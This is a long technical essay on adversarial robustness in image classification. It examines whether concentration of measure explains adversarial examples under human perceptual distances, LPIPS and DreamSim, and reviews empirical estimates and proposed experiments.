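Some tests have people judge similarity of meaning almost directly. In the THINGS project, people saw pictures of three different objects and picked the odd one out, about 4.7 million times in total. Fu and colleagues give an example of a comparison at this level, asking whether a kitchen is more like a giraffe or a beach, which nobody answers by comparing brightness. Such judgments produce a map of concepts that depends heavily on h and is little help in comparing two photographs of the same ox.

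But robustness is arguably about meaning. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, describe the underlying goal as giving the same label to images with the same content, but note that judging the content "would require a human oracle". Borji proposes the same definition of an adversarial change as Suggala and colleagues, but doesn't require the change to be small. Under Borji's definition, people's labels alone determine which changes an attacker may make.

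It is easy to see what goes wrong if the labels enter the distance itself. Take any distance d₀ and add a penalty of 10 whenever human labels differ:

d(x, y) = d₀(x, y) + 10 · [h(x) ≠ h(y)]

The bracket equals 1 if the labels differ and 0 if they don't. If d₀ obeys the triangle inequality, so does d. If ε is below 10, no change of size ε or less can alter a human label, so people are robust on every picture. But this would also be true if people had chosen every label by tossing a coin and remembered the result, so human robustness under such a distance isn't a finding about people or pictures.

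The penalty would also invalidate the argument from human vision against concentration. Suppose the two halves of a sphere with 3,072 dimensions are labeled "north" and "south". Without the penalty, a move of 0.1 can take almost any point across the equator. With the penalty, crossing requires a move of at least 10, and H(1/2, ε) falls from nearly 1 to at most 1/2, even though the points themselves haven't moved. The penalty affects the error-region theorem less, because it doesn't change distances between points with the same label. Each half of the sphere is as concentrated as before, so a classifier that errs on 1% of each half still has errors close to almost every point.

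### Small differences add up

The strict metric seems to avoid all this because it depends only on what people can tell apart. But we can't treat things people can't tell apart as being at distance zero. Two things at distance zero from a third must be at distance zero from each other, yet people can sometimes tell two things apart even when they can't tell either from a third.

Weber's law holds that people notice a difference only when it is a large enough fraction of the original amount. Suppose the fraction for weights is 10%. A person then can't tell 100 grams from 106, or 106 from 112, but can tell 100 from 112, a 12% difference, so indiscriminability is not transitive.

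The same rule means that a person would notice an extra 6 grams on a 50-gram weight but not on a 100-gram one. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, point out more generally that whether people detect a change to a picture depends on the picture. A norm assigns the same size to a change wherever it occurs, so no norm can reproduce this. Theorems about straight-line distance on a sphere therefore don't automatically apply to human perception.

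Indiscriminability can still yield a proper distance. Kamberov counts the steps in the shortest chain from one input to another, where each step is too small to notice. In the example, 100 grams is one step from 106, two steps from 112 and 25 steps from a kilogram. These step counts obey the triangle inequality, and the distance is infinite if no chain connects the two inputs.

The short proof of the error-region theorem works without this repair. The older proof expands a set twice, so it can only show that most inputs lie within two steps of an error, and people may be able to notice a change of two steps.

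In 1951 the philosopher Nelson Goodman suggested a different repair, which counts two things as the same only if they match exactly the same other things. By this rule 100 and 106 grams differ, because 112 grams matches 106 but not 100. A person could work this out by comparing both with a 112-gram weight. The new relation is transitive, but on an ideal scale it is useless for the theorem, because each weight in the middle of the range now counts as different from every other weight, and no change is small enough to go unnoticed. The strict metric therefore needs a rule about which comparisons people may make.

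### Why every labelling splits some indiscriminable pair

A row of 26 weights can run from 100 grams to a kilogram with each weight a little under 10% heavier than the one before. People can't tell any weight from the next. If they call the first one "light" and the last one "heavy", the label has to change somewhere in between, so two weights that feel the same have different labels.

Kamberov's Observation 1 is the general version. If every two inputs are linked by a chain of indiscriminable steps, then any classifier that uses at least two labels gives different labels to some indiscriminable pair, and every label it uses occurs in such a pair. The proof doesn't depend on how the classifier works, so it applies to people as well as networks.

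Observation 2 covers inputs that fall into separate islands. Chains of indiscriminable pairs connect all the inputs within an island but never reach another island. A labelling therefore avoids splitting indiscriminable pairs only if it gives every input in an island the same label. Three islands allow two or three categories, for example, but not four. If a task requires more categories than there are islands, any classifier that uses all of them will split at least one indiscriminable pair, however it is trained.

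Kamberov's assumption that people give indiscriminable inputs the same label can't hold for all possible pixel arrays. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Changing one value by one brightness step at a time can turn any such picture into any other in at most about 38 million steps, and nobody would notice a single step. Somewhere between an ox and a teapot, people's labels must therefore change between two arrays that they can't tell apart. But no camera would produce most of the arrays along the way. Natural photographs alone could form many separate groups, where no photograph in one group is indistinguishable from a photograph in another, and the assumption could then hold for them.

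The chain argument proves only that at least one matching pair has different labels, which is a much weaker result than the prediction-change theorem. Suppose weights are spread evenly between 100 grams and a kilogram, and people call everything above 550 grams heavy. Only weights between 500 and 605 grams, about 12% of the total, match a weight with the other label. The bound from human stability then implies that H(1/2, ε) is at most 0.56, so this space isn't concentrated even though many matching pairs have different labels.

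Philosophers call this argument the sorites paradox. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it from being a heap, yet removing grains one at a time eventually leaves a single grain. With weights, the tempting premise is that two weights that feel the same deserve the same label. Applying it 25 times leads from "100 grams is light" to "a kilogram is light".

Someone who rejects the premise has to accept a boundary between two things that nobody can tell apart. Timothy Williamson, whose definition of indiscriminability Kamberov uses, accepts this. He holds that even vague words have sharp boundaries, but that people can't know where they are. On his account, discriminating two things means coming to know that they are distinct, and knowledge requires a margin for error. A person who calls a weight near the boundary light doesn't know that it is, even if they are right, because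 they could too easily have been wrong. This also explains why indiscriminability isn't transitive, because two differences can each be too small to give knowledge while their sum is large enough. The issue isn't settled, and Delia Graff argued in 2001 against the common view that looking the same isn't transitive.

If h is left undefined in unclear cases, "light" never borders "heavy", but "unclear" then works as a third label. A chain of cases from clear to unclear still has to cross the boundary between them somewhere.

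### Does similarity come before categories?

In "Seven Strictures on Similarity" (1972), Goodman argued that calling two things similar is almost meaningless until someone specifies in what respect. In his example, an onlooker at an airport may group luggage by shape or colour, while a pilot cares about its weight and a passenger about who owns it. If people's interests and categories determine which respects matter, similarity can't be an independent foundation for those categories.

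The psychologist Amos Tversky showed in 1977 that similarity judgements can break the rules of distance. People said that North Korea was more like China than China was like North Korea. He explained this with a model in which the similarity of a to b is

s(a, b) = θ · f(A ∩ B) − α · f(A − B) − β · f(B − A).

A and B are the sets of features people attribute to the two things, f measures how much a set of features counts, and θ, α and β are weights. As an invented example, suppose China has ten equally important features, North Korea has four, and they share three. With θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, North Korea's similarity to China is 0.8, but China's similarity to North Korea is −2.8. The short proof of the error-region theorem is still valid despite this asymmetry.

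Tversky also found a more troublesome effect when he asked people which of three countries was most like Austria. When the choices were Sweden, Poland and Hungary, about half picked Sweden. When Norway replaced Poland, only about one in seven did. Sweden and Norway formed an obvious group, which made Sweden seem less similar to Austria. If the same thing happens with pictures, d isn't even a function of two pictures, because it also depends on which others are shown.

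In 1985, Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin pointed out that a plum and a lawnmower share any number of properties, such as weighing less than a given large amount. Counting shared properties therefore can't explain why people group some things together and not others. They argued that people use their theories about the world to do this. For example, people may conclude from what they believe about drunkenness that a man who jumps into a swimming pool fully dressed is drunk, although jumping into pools is hardly part of how they picture drunk people.

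Medin, Robert Goldstone and Dedre Gentner replied to Goodman in 1993. They agreed that things are similar only in particular respects, but argued that the act of comparison selects those respects in regular ways. In one demonstration, people described an ambiguous figure as having three prongs when it was beside a three-pronged figure, and four when it was beside a four-pronged one. So the respects vary, but psychologists can study and predict how. Goldstone added in 1994 that similarity is constrained enough to support many categories, partly because perception combines features automatically, without needing a theory.

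Goodman's objection that similarity depends on the respect in which things are compared is strong against questions like "which is closer?" but weak against discrimination tests. A person asked whether two pictures differ can count any difference they see, without deciding whether colour matters more than shape.

Categories can still affect what people can see. In another 1994 study, Goldstone taught people to sort squares by size or by brightness. Afterwards they were better at telling apart squares they had learned to put in different categories. Winawer and colleagues found a related effect in 2007 with Russian speakers, whose language has separate basic words for lighter and darker blue. They distinguished two blues faster when the blues had different names, while English speakers showed no advantage. The Russian speakers' advantage disappeared when they had to rehearse digits silently,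 which suggests they were using the words during the task.

So even a discrimination test measures perception that learning categories has partly shaped. This causal influence differs from defining the distance d by the human labels h. If learning the word "ox" makes people more sensitive to differences between oxen and other animals, then perceived distances are unusually large across human category boundaries, which would help explain why people are robust. Goldstone could detect such an effect only because his test measured discrimination without asking for the category. If the distance had included a penalty for different labels, the effect would have appeared whether or not training had changed perception.

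### What goes into LPIPS and DreamSim

A million pictures form about 500 billion pairs, too many for people to judge, so researchers collect judgements on a sample and train a metric to predict the rest. The best-known such metric is LPIPS, from Zhang and colleagues. It feeds two image patches into a network, usually one trained to recognise objects, compares the network's internal responses at several layers, and adds up the squared differences. In the usual version, the human judgements set only the weight of each type of response, which for one network meant fitting 1,472 numbers.

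LPIPS squares the differences between network activations, and squared distances can break the triangle inequality. For example, three points at 0, 1 and 2 on a line have squared distances of 1, 1 and 4. Voráček and Hein take the square root, which restores the inequality and lets them prove robustness guarantees for a classifier under LPIPS. Two different pictures can still be at distance zero if they produce identical activations in the network.

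A more serious worry is that the network learned from ImageNet, whose photographs carry human labels, so a metric d built on it might depend on h. Zhang and colleagues tested this by comparing networks trained with and without labels. Without any fitting to the judgements, three networks trained with labels matched people's choices between 67.0% and 68.9% of the time, compared with 63.2% for straight-line pixel distance. People matched one another 73.9% of the time. Networks trained without labels, either to put scrambled pieces of photographs in order or to predict one part of an image's data from another, did about as well as those trained with them. Networks with random weights did little better than the older metrics. A network therefore needs some training to match people this well, but it doesn't need human labels.

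A metric may not even need training to handle simple distortions. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) presents one that uses no training data. On the same-or-different judgements, LPIPS outperformed it by only 5.8% and did worse on one type of distortion.

Zhang and colleagues also found that networks with better features for classifying objects tended to predict similarity judgements better, with a correlation of 0.64. They attribute both abilities to representing important structure in the world. A critic could instead argue that similarity judgements just reflect category membership, but networks trained without labels also predicted these judgements well, which favours the first explanation, at least for small patches.

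It is harder to show that DreamSim, the metric from Fu and colleagues, doesn't rely on human categories. It combines three networks and adjusts well under 1% of their parameters to fit the human judgements. One of them, DINO, was trained without labels, but the other two, CLIP and OpenCLIP, were trained to match pictures with captions, which are full of category words. The human judgements can't correct for this across categories because each compares pictures from a single category, so if DreamSim puts an ox far from a teapot, that distance comes mostly from the original networks. The reliance on captions looks avoidable, though, because DINO's output matched human judgements on about 90% of the test triplets without any adjustment, compared with 96.16% for the full DreamSim.

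That last figure is easy to overinterpret because Fu and colleagues had removed every triplet on which people disagreed. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (Wang, Nitzan and colleagues, 2026) reports less favourable results from a dataset of about a million judgements on sets of three pictures. People picked the odd one out in a stated respect, such as colour, pose or background.

| Who or what picks the odd one out | Agreement with a randomly chosen person |
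|---|---|
| Guessing | 33.3% |
| LPIPS | 46.2% |
| DreamSim | 50.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general AI model | 58.4% |
| Another person | 67.5% |

LPIPS and DreamSim give the same distance between two images whichever respect people are asked to judge, so they were bound to do badly here. The results illustrate Goodman's point, since no single distance can match people's answers about both colour and pose. The last row is not an upper limit on a metric's score. If four out of five people choose the same picture, two random answers agree 68% of the time, but a metric that always picks that picture agrees with people 80% of the time.

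Wang and colleagues trained their own metric to follow an instruction stating the respect in which to compare pictures. It came within 2.8 points of the agreement between people, but the gap was still 10 points on pictures from unfamiliar image-processing programs. When instructed to compare the number of objects, the metric rated a pair of ducks as more similar to other pairs of ducks than to pairs of other things. Two ducks and two cups are equal in number, so the category labels (h) were directly affecting the similarity measure (d).

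Textures can be used to test similarity metrics without object categories. Two patches cut from the same texture, such as gravel, can differ in almost every pixel and still look like the same material. *Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion* (2026) compared 10,000 pairs of real patches with pairs in which one patch was computer-generated. Of the metrics tested, DreamSim most consistently scored the real pairs as closest. It therefore also tracks features of appearance unrelated to naming objects, even though parts of it were trained on captions.

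### The metrics have adversarial examples too

LPIPS and DreamSim are neural networks, so attackers can fool them too. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) applies adversarial attacks to such metrics. This matters for the theorem because H depends on which pictures are close under the metric.

The two ways a metric can fail have opposite effects on H. If the metric assigns a large distance to an invisible change, it leaves out pictures that people would call close, and expansions come out too small. If it assigns a small distance to two pictures that look quite different, expansions come out too large, and the space can seem concentrated when it isn't. An attack on a classifier that stays within a small LPIPS distance may exploit the second failure, by finding a picture that LPIPS rates as close to the original but people see as quite different.

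*LipSim* (2023) presents a metric with provable robustness. Such guarantees usually limit how much a small change in pixel values can change the distance, which addresses the first failure but not the second. A metric that returned zero for every pair of pictures would satisfy any such limit but would be useless for measuring similarity.

### Which distances leave the theorem with something to say?

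One way to test whether the distance d depends on h is to imagine that people changed their categories, for example by merging "ox" and "bison", while their eyesight stayed the same. If d would change too, it does.

If people changed their categories, data from discrimination tests would stay the same, apart from whatever influence the old categories had on how people see. Most judgements about small patches would also stay the same, as would a version of LPIPS built on a network trained without labels. With any of these measures, nobody can work out H from the labels. If H turned out to be close to 1, we could learn something about pictures from the error-region theorem that we couldn't learn from a list of the classifier's disagreements with people. Human robustness would also count as evidence, because the chain argument shows that people can give different labels to two pictures they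 can't tell apart, and how often they do so is an empirical question.

DreamSim would change only after someone retrained its networks on new captions, and its distances between pictures from different categories would probably change most. The answers about kitchens and giraffes would change more directly, and a distance with a label penalty would change by definition. DreamSim could still support a claim that a classifier's errors lie close to other pictures of the same category. It would be poor evidence that human categories are far apart, because people were never asked about that.

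A discrimination test doesn't rely on human categories, but it covers only the pairs that people have seen. It also identifies only very small differences, which makes concentration harder to establish than under a looser distance. Researchers who extend the test with a learned metric take on that metric's errors. They can, however, keep the sources of d and h separate fairly easily by using different people. Bird experts could name the species in a set of photographs while people who know no species judge whether two photographs differ. If errors then turned out to lie next to almost every photograph, the critic couldn't attribute the distances to the experts' categories.

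## Are natural images concentrated, and under which distance?

Researchers have estimated H for several standard datasets of small images, always using pixel distances, and the best estimates are close to the lowest value H can take. These estimates don't establish whether images are concentrated under a human metric, but much of the method also applies there.

### Estimating H from a sample

Calculating H(α, ε) exactly would require knowing the distribution μ and checking every set with probability α, but researchers have only a sample, such as the 60,000 images in CIFAR-10.

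An error set consisting of any 5% of the sampled pictures can't represent a classifier that gets 5% of new pictures wrong. A new picture from the same source would almost never be identical to one in the set, so the set's true probability is about zero. Using this set would make H seem to be 5%, because few other sampled pictures lie within 8 brightness steps of those in the set, and the expansion therefore adds almost nothing.

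In 2019, Mahloujifar and colleagues avoided this problem by searching only among simple shapes. When distance was defined as the largest change to any pixel value, they drew boxes around dense clusters of pictures and used everything outside the boxes as the error set. They chose the boxes using one part of the data and measured the expansion on the rest. They proved that the estimate converges to H if the numbers of boxes and pictures grow together at suitable rates.

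With 40 boxes on CIFAR-10 and changes of up to 8 steps, the expansion covered 13.7% of the pictures used to place the boxes but 18.1% of the held-out pictures. Results for sets defined by neural networks carried over to new pictures much worse.

Apart from sampling error, such an estimate can be too high but not too low. Any set the search finds is a valid candidate, so its expansion is at least H, but the search may miss a set that expands less. A poor search therefore makes a space look more concentrated than it is.

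Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, showed how much this matters. Their candidates were half-spaces, each containing every picture whose weighted sum of pixel values falls below some cutoff.

The darkest 5% of pictures, for example, form a half-space. If an attacker can change each pixel value by at most 8 steps, the average brightness can fall by at most 8 steps, so only pictures within 8 steps of the cutoff can enter the set. Prescott and colleagues started their search for good weights from the directions in which the pictures vary most.

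They checked the method on artificial data for which they could calculate H: 30,000 points from a spherical Gaussian distribution in 784 dimensions. Each coordinate could change by up to one standard deviation. For α = 5%, the true value of H was 25.95%. Half-spaces gave an estimate of 26.4%, while the older method gave 89.8%, which would have wrongly suggested that the space was strongly concentrated.

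In the same cloud, the share of points that can reach an error set depends on the choice of distance, even between two pixel distances. Suppose the error set is the half of the cloud where the first coordinate is below zero. If no coordinate can change by more than one standard deviation, only 84% of points can reach the set. Changing all 784 coordinates by that much moves a point a straight-line distance of 28 standard deviations. An attacker who could move a point that whole distance along the first coordinate would reach the set from almost any point.

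The table shows what the two methods found for real pictures.

| Pictures | Change allowed per pixel value, out of 255 | Size of the error set | Expansion, older method | Expansion, half-spaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 77 | about 1.2% | 7.2% | 1.75% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 5% to 6% | 18.1% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16 | about 5% | 28.8% | 7.3% |

A set's expansion can't be smaller than the set itself, so these estimates restrict H to a narrow range. For CIFAR-10, with an error set of 5.2% and changes of up to 8 steps, H must be between about 5.2% and 6.3%, so these pictures aren't concentrated at that distance.

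### How far networks fall short

In 2019, it still seemed that concentration might explain the weaknesses of the best digit classifiers. A robust network by Madry and colleagues had an error within reach of 10.7% of MNIST digits, and the older method suggested that no classifier with a similar error rate could get that share below 8.3%. The half-space results removed that explanation. For CIFAR-10, the gap was already large under the older method, at 53.0% for the network and 29.2% for the estimate.

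Networks have since become more robust. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks them by the percentage of pictures they still label correctly under a standard set of attacks. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* quotes a score of 71.07% for a 2023 network on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8 steps, and Bartoldson and colleagues reported 73.71% in 2024. These scores may overstate the networks' robustness, because a stronger attack could find more errors. By the half-space estimate, the best possible robustness for a classifier with a 5.2% error rate is at least 93.7%.

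*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* reports an ordinary network that mislabels 5.22% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, the same share as Prescott and colleagues' error set. For a network with this error rate, concentration makes nearby errors unavoidable for at most 6.3% of pictures, but attacks with changes of up to 8 steps fooled this network on every picture.

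Prescott and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier reaching 93.7% may be impossible to train. It would have to classify every picture correctly except, for example, the very dark ones. Their result shows only that the geometry of the data allows such a classifier to exist.

### Larger pictures

Photographs larger than CIFAR-10's 32-pixel-wide pictures are probably not concentrated either. Changing each pixel value by up to 8 steps lowers a picture's average brightness by at most 8 steps, whether it has three thousand pixel values or three million. The expansion of the darkest 5% of pictures therefore doesn't grow with resolution, as long as average brightness varies about as much among large photographs as among small ones.

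Networks do become easier to fool, though. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 16 networks at each of four resolutions on three collections of pictures, and measured how large a change it took to fool each network on 90% of the pictures it had labelled correctly. The table shows the typical change per pixel value for the most robust network at each resolution.

| Task | 64 by 64 pixels | 400 by 400 pixels |
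|---|---|---|
| Name the food | 4.5 steps | 1.9 steps |
| Name the vegetable seed | 6.6 steps | 1.7 steps |
| Name the AI system that made the picture | 2.1 steps | 0.4 steps |

The darkest 5% of images limit H here too, because a typical change of 2 steps can't lower the average brightness by more than 2 steps at any resolution. Concentration therefore can't explain the trend. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes from the networks' design or from some other interaction between geometry and data.

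They also tested the assumption behind Shafahi and colleagues' guarantee, that each class has a fairly low peak density. They put a box around each class and found that its volume shrinks roughly like exp(−λn), where n is the number of pixel values. For vegetable seeds, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 by 96. At the distortions they measured, the guarantee applies only if λ is below about 0.0003. The estimates of λ are rough, because most of the pictures were flipped, rotated or cropped copies of a few hundred originals per class, but they would have to be too high by a factor of thousands for the guarantee to apply.

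### Limits that take account of human uncertainty

The best possible classifier in these estimates makes its errors on easy pictures, so Zhang and Evans looked for a limit that applies to classifiers that learning might produce. They required the error set to contain pictures that people find hard to label.

They used CIFAR-10H, a dataset in which several people labelled each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures. The label uncertainty of a picture is

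1 − p(official label) + p(most popular other label),

where p is the share of people who chose that label. If 90% of people say "cat", 8% say "dog" and the official label is "cat", the uncertainty is 0.1 + 0.08 = 0.18. An even split between "cat" and "dog" gives 1. If everyone says "dog" but the official label is "cat", the uncertainty is 2.

More than 80% of the pictures have an uncertainty below 0.1, and about 2% (some 200 pictures) are above 0.7. Zhang and Evans also mention some 400 pictures above 1.2, which can't be right if only about 200 are above 0.7. Leading robust networks tend to fail on the pictures that people find hard. The pictures they get wrong have an average uncertainty between 0.17 and 0.23, compared with less than 0.1 for the whole test set.

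Zhang and Evans then searched again for the set that expands least, accepting only sets with an average uncertainty of at least 0.17. For classifiers with an error rate of at least 8% and changes of up to 8 steps, the estimated limit on robustness fell from about 90% to about 82%. The best network at the time reached 66%.

That network was vulnerable on 34% of pictures. The 8% error rate accounts for 8 of those 34 percentage points, concentration for 2, and the requirement of human uncertainty for another 8, leaving 16 unexplained. Zhang and Evans conclude that uncertain pictures may explain more of the vulnerability than concentration does.

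That conclusion is reasonable given these numbers, but 82% isn't a proven upper limit. The search covered only groups of cubes, so a better set could raise the figure. It also used just 5,000 pictures to choose the set and 5,000 to test it.

Another of their experiments suggests that very ambiguous pictures explain only a small part of the problem. They let a robust network decline to answer on the 2% of pictures with the highest uncertainty. Its accuracy under attack rose from 59.5% to 60.4%, out of a maximum possible gain of 1.2 points. Attacks succeeded on roughly 85% of those pictures, a much higher rate than on the rest, but those pictures accounted for less than 2 of the 40.5 percentage points of failures.

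### Do human labels remove the circularity?

With the new requirement, the limit depends on which pictures people find hard to label, so relabelling the pictures can change it. The distance d is still computed from pixel values alone, so it doesn't depend on the labels.

But the threshold of 0.17 comes from the errors of existing networks. The calculation assumes that future classifiers will fail on the same sort of picture, then estimates how robust they can be. A classifier whose errors were all on clear but dark pictures could exceed the limit, because that assumption would not hold for it. The new limit therefore covers only classifiers that fail on the same sort of picture as today's, while the original theorem covers every classifier with a given error rate.

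The objection that the argument is circular is therefore somewhat stronger. Zhang and Evans use as inputs both how often a classifier disagrees with people and information about where it disagrees, which is part of what the theorem was supposed to establish. This makes their limit more realistic but less of an independent explanation.

The definition of an error is also a problem. If people define the correct label, it should be the one that most people choose. No other label could then be more popular, so label uncertainty could never exceed 1. A score of 2 means that the official label is wrong and that a network that disagrees with it is right.

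A few such pictures can distort the average. Suppose a network gets 800 pictures wrong by the official labels, and 60 of them are mislabelled pictures with a score of 1.8. Those 60 contribute 0.135 to the average uncertainty, which is most of the threshold value. Using the majority label would remove them from the error set and probably lower the threshold.

The repeated labels are more useful for measuring how often people disagree with one another, which gives a baseline for judging how often a classifier disagrees with people. A 5% error rate matters much less if people are evenly split on the misclassified pictures than if they all agree on them.

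### Ten dimensions or three thousand?

Neither H nor any of the estimates of it so far depends on the classifier. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* instead measures how many dimensions a classifier's categories occupy.

The study's main measure is the participation ratio, which is the square of a sample's total variance divided by the sum of the squared variances in each direction. Ten directions with equal variance give a ratio of 10, and adding thousands of directions with almost no variance barely changes it. A second measure estimates dimension by comparing each image's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In two dimensions, the second neighbour is at least 10% farther away 83% of the time, but in 20 dimensions this happens only 15% of the time. This measure underestimates the dimension when there are many dimensions and few samples.

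| Sample | Participation ratio | Neighbour measure |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs of one class | about 10 | about 20 |
| Images made from noise that the most robust networks assign to one class | about 250 | at least 150 |
| Images made from noise that an ordinary network assigns to one class | about 3,060 | at least 500 |

Moderately robust networks fall between the last two rows. One such network, which withstood attacks on 43% of pictures, had participation ratios from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs.

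These differences count against a purely geometric explanation of adversarial examples. All the networks are tested on the same photographs with the same pixel distance, so H is the same for any two with equal error rates. Yet their accuracy under attack ranges from 0% to more than 70%. The dimension that seems to matter is a property of the network, which is also the study's argument against the concentration theories. Training can change that dimension.

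It is less clear that high dimension *causes* the vulnerability. The study also finds that a network's category regions lie farther from random images when those regions have fewer dimensions, and that more robust networks have more distant regions. Part of this follows from the meaning of robustness. If no small change can make a network label an image of a dog as a cat, its cat region can't be close to that image. The link with dimension is more informative, but it is a correlation across 18 networks that also differ in other ways.

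The 90% confidence cutoff may also contribute. Ordinary networks often label real photographs with at least 95% confidence, while the robust networks typically have 60% to 70% confidence, even when they are right. The cutoff is therefore much stricter for robust networks and excludes many photographs they label correctly.

### Is the comparison with people fair?

The main comparison is between 3,060 dimensions for a network's "cat" and about 10 for people's, but the figure for people covers only photographs. People still see a cat after a little noise in any pixel direction, so their cat region strictly has all 3,072 dimensions. The network's does too, because a small enough change to any pixel leaves its confidence above 90%. The regions differ in how far they extend in each direction, and that depends on which images are in the sample.

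If cat photographs vary equally in ten directions, with a total variance of 180 (plausible for pictures of this size), their participation ratio is 10. Mixing every photograph half and half with random static raises the ratio to about 58, and people could probably still recognise many of the cats. With 40% cat and 60% static, the ratio is about 167. If people still saw cats in those pictures, the ratio for images that people recognise as cats would be close to the 250 of the most robust networks.

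Using the same photographs for both sides would also change the comparison. The ordinary network agrees with the official labels on almost 95% of photographs, so the photographs it calls cats are mostly the ones people call cats. The network's cat category would also have about ten dimensions if it were measured on those photographs.

People don't see a cat in pure static, while the ordinary network confidently labels it a cat, and this part of the finding holds for any choice of sample. But the comparison can't show that people's categories have 300 times fewer dimensions, or that the most robust networks are still far from human.

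A test on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, casts further doubt on what the dimensions mean. The study looked for images that CLIP matches strongly with phrases such as "a photo of a bedroom" and with a string of random letters. The region of matching images had about the same number of dimensions for every text, more than 135,000 out of 150,528. People have no concept of the random string, so a high dimension alone can't measure how far a network's concept departs from a human one. The study also required a match about twice as strong as real photographs usually get, so the "bedroom" region probably leaves out most photographs of bedrooms.

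Even for the most robust networks, the directions in which these images vary most match those of real photographs only slightly better than chance, so a low dimension isn't evidence of agreement either.

Finally, the study measures dimensions and distances in pixel space, and both could be quite different under a metric based on what people see. Two random squares of static are very far apart in pixel distance but look much the same to people. A region that fills nearly all of pixel space is mostly static, and that static might take up very little room under a human metric.

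### Robustness under LPIPS

Voráček and Hein built a CIFAR-10 classifier with guaranteed robustness under a perceptual distance, a version of LPIPS that leaves out the weights fitted to human judgements.

The classifier stores labeled prototypes and gives a new picture the label of the nearest one. Suppose the nearest prototype with the right label is 0.2 away and the nearest with a wrong label is 0.8 away. By the triangle inequality, an attacker has to move the picture at least 0.3 to change the answer. Voráček and Hein use the same idea to prove tighter guarantees.

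Their classifier labelled 80.3% of pictures correctly. For 40.5% of pictures, they could guarantee that its answer was correct and would stay correct under any change within a fixed LPIPS distance. It still labelled 70.3% correctly under the strongest attack they tried, so its true robustness lies between 40.5% and 70.3%. An earlier network, which Laidlaw and colleagues trained to resist LPIPS attacks, had a robustness of at most 9.8%.

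Voráček and Hein's guarantee implies an upper bound on H, though they don't estimate H themselves. Their classifier is wrong on 19.7% of pictures. If people's labels don't change within that LPIPS distance, at least 40.5% of pictures have no error within it. The expansion of the error set then covers at most 59.5% of pictures, so H for α = 19.7% is at most 59.5%. In a strongly concentrated space, H would be close to 100%.

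This is evidence only about LPIPS, though, which differs from human judgments of similarity. When attackers could change each pixel value by up to 2 steps, the classifier's accuracy fell to 23%, and at 8 steps it fell to 0%. At least 17.5% of pictures must therefore have had the LPIPS guarantee and still been misclassified after a 2-step change. Those 2-step changes must lie outside the guaranteed LPIPS distance, although people would barely notice them. LPIPS evidently assigns large distances to some nearly invisible changes, so expansions under LPIPS leave out pictures that people would count as close.

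### How to estimate H for a human metric

None of the studies above estimates H under a human metric. A rough upper bound might be easy to get, because it needs only one set that expands slowly. Suppose people always notice when a picture becomes more than 10% darker, and take the darkest 5% of photographs as the error set. Outside that set, only photographs up to about 11% brighter than the cutoff could be mistaken for one in it. If those make up 2% of all photographs, H is at most 7%. Shifting a picture sideways by a pixel can be a large change in pixel distance, but it hardly changes the picture's brightness, so it doesn't help the attacker here.

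The weak point is the word "always". An attacker might darken only the corners, where people rarely look, or hide the change in a busy texture. A proper test would have to look for such tricks, and would also try many other sets:

1. Researchers choose a large collection of photographs and fix the viewing conditions, such as two pictures side by side for five seconds.
2. They ask people whether pairs of pictures are the same, using identical pairs, noise, shifts and changes of brightness. From the answers they find the largest pixel change and the largest LPIPS distance that people reliably miss, with a version of LPIPS whose network never saw human labels. Two pictures count as close if *either* measure is below its limit, which repairs the failure in Voráček and Hein's results.
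3. They use half of the photographs to search for sets that expand little. LPIPS can be written as a straight-line distance between lists of network responses, so the half-space method works on those lists. Some points in that space correspond to no picture, which can only push the estimate up.
4. They measure the best sets and their expansions on the other half of the photographs. They also do this within each class, because classes may be far apart but concentrated inside.
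5. They attack the result. For photographs that seem to be outside the expansion, they search for altered versions inside the set and ask people to compare the two. Every pair that people can't tell apart shows that the expansion was too small.
6. They run the same search on artificial data with a known H and a similar spread, to see how much it overestimates.

The last step guards against mistaking a failed search for concentration. The older method made this mistake and reported 89.8% when the true value was about 26%.

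Suppose the test finds a set that holds 1% of photographs, its expansion holds only 3%, and the attacks in step 5 don't change this much. The premise of the error-region theorem would then be false for photographs under the strict metric. The brightness argument makes this the most likely result. If 60% of photographs were each indiscriminable from some image that a real network gets wrong, concentration could account for at most 3 percentage points, and the rest would have to come from the network.

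Suppose instead that every 1% set the search finds expands to cover nearly all images, and that the search works well on the artificial data. That wouldn't prove concentration, because the search might have missed a set that grows more slowly. But it would be good evidence that if a classifier disagrees with people on a small share of photographs, most photographs are close to one of those. Nobody could have worked that out from the labels.

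Researchers could test the charge of circularity by repeating the procedure with a distance that does depend on categories, such as DreamSim, which builds on networks trained with captions. If H were high only under that distance, the critic could fairly say that the categories had produced the result. That explanation would be hard to defend if both distances gave similar values.

The allowed distance ε matters in every case, so the researchers should report H for a range of ε values, from changes nobody can see to changes that make one ox look like another. They should mainly check whether H gets close to 1 while people still can't tell the pictures apart.
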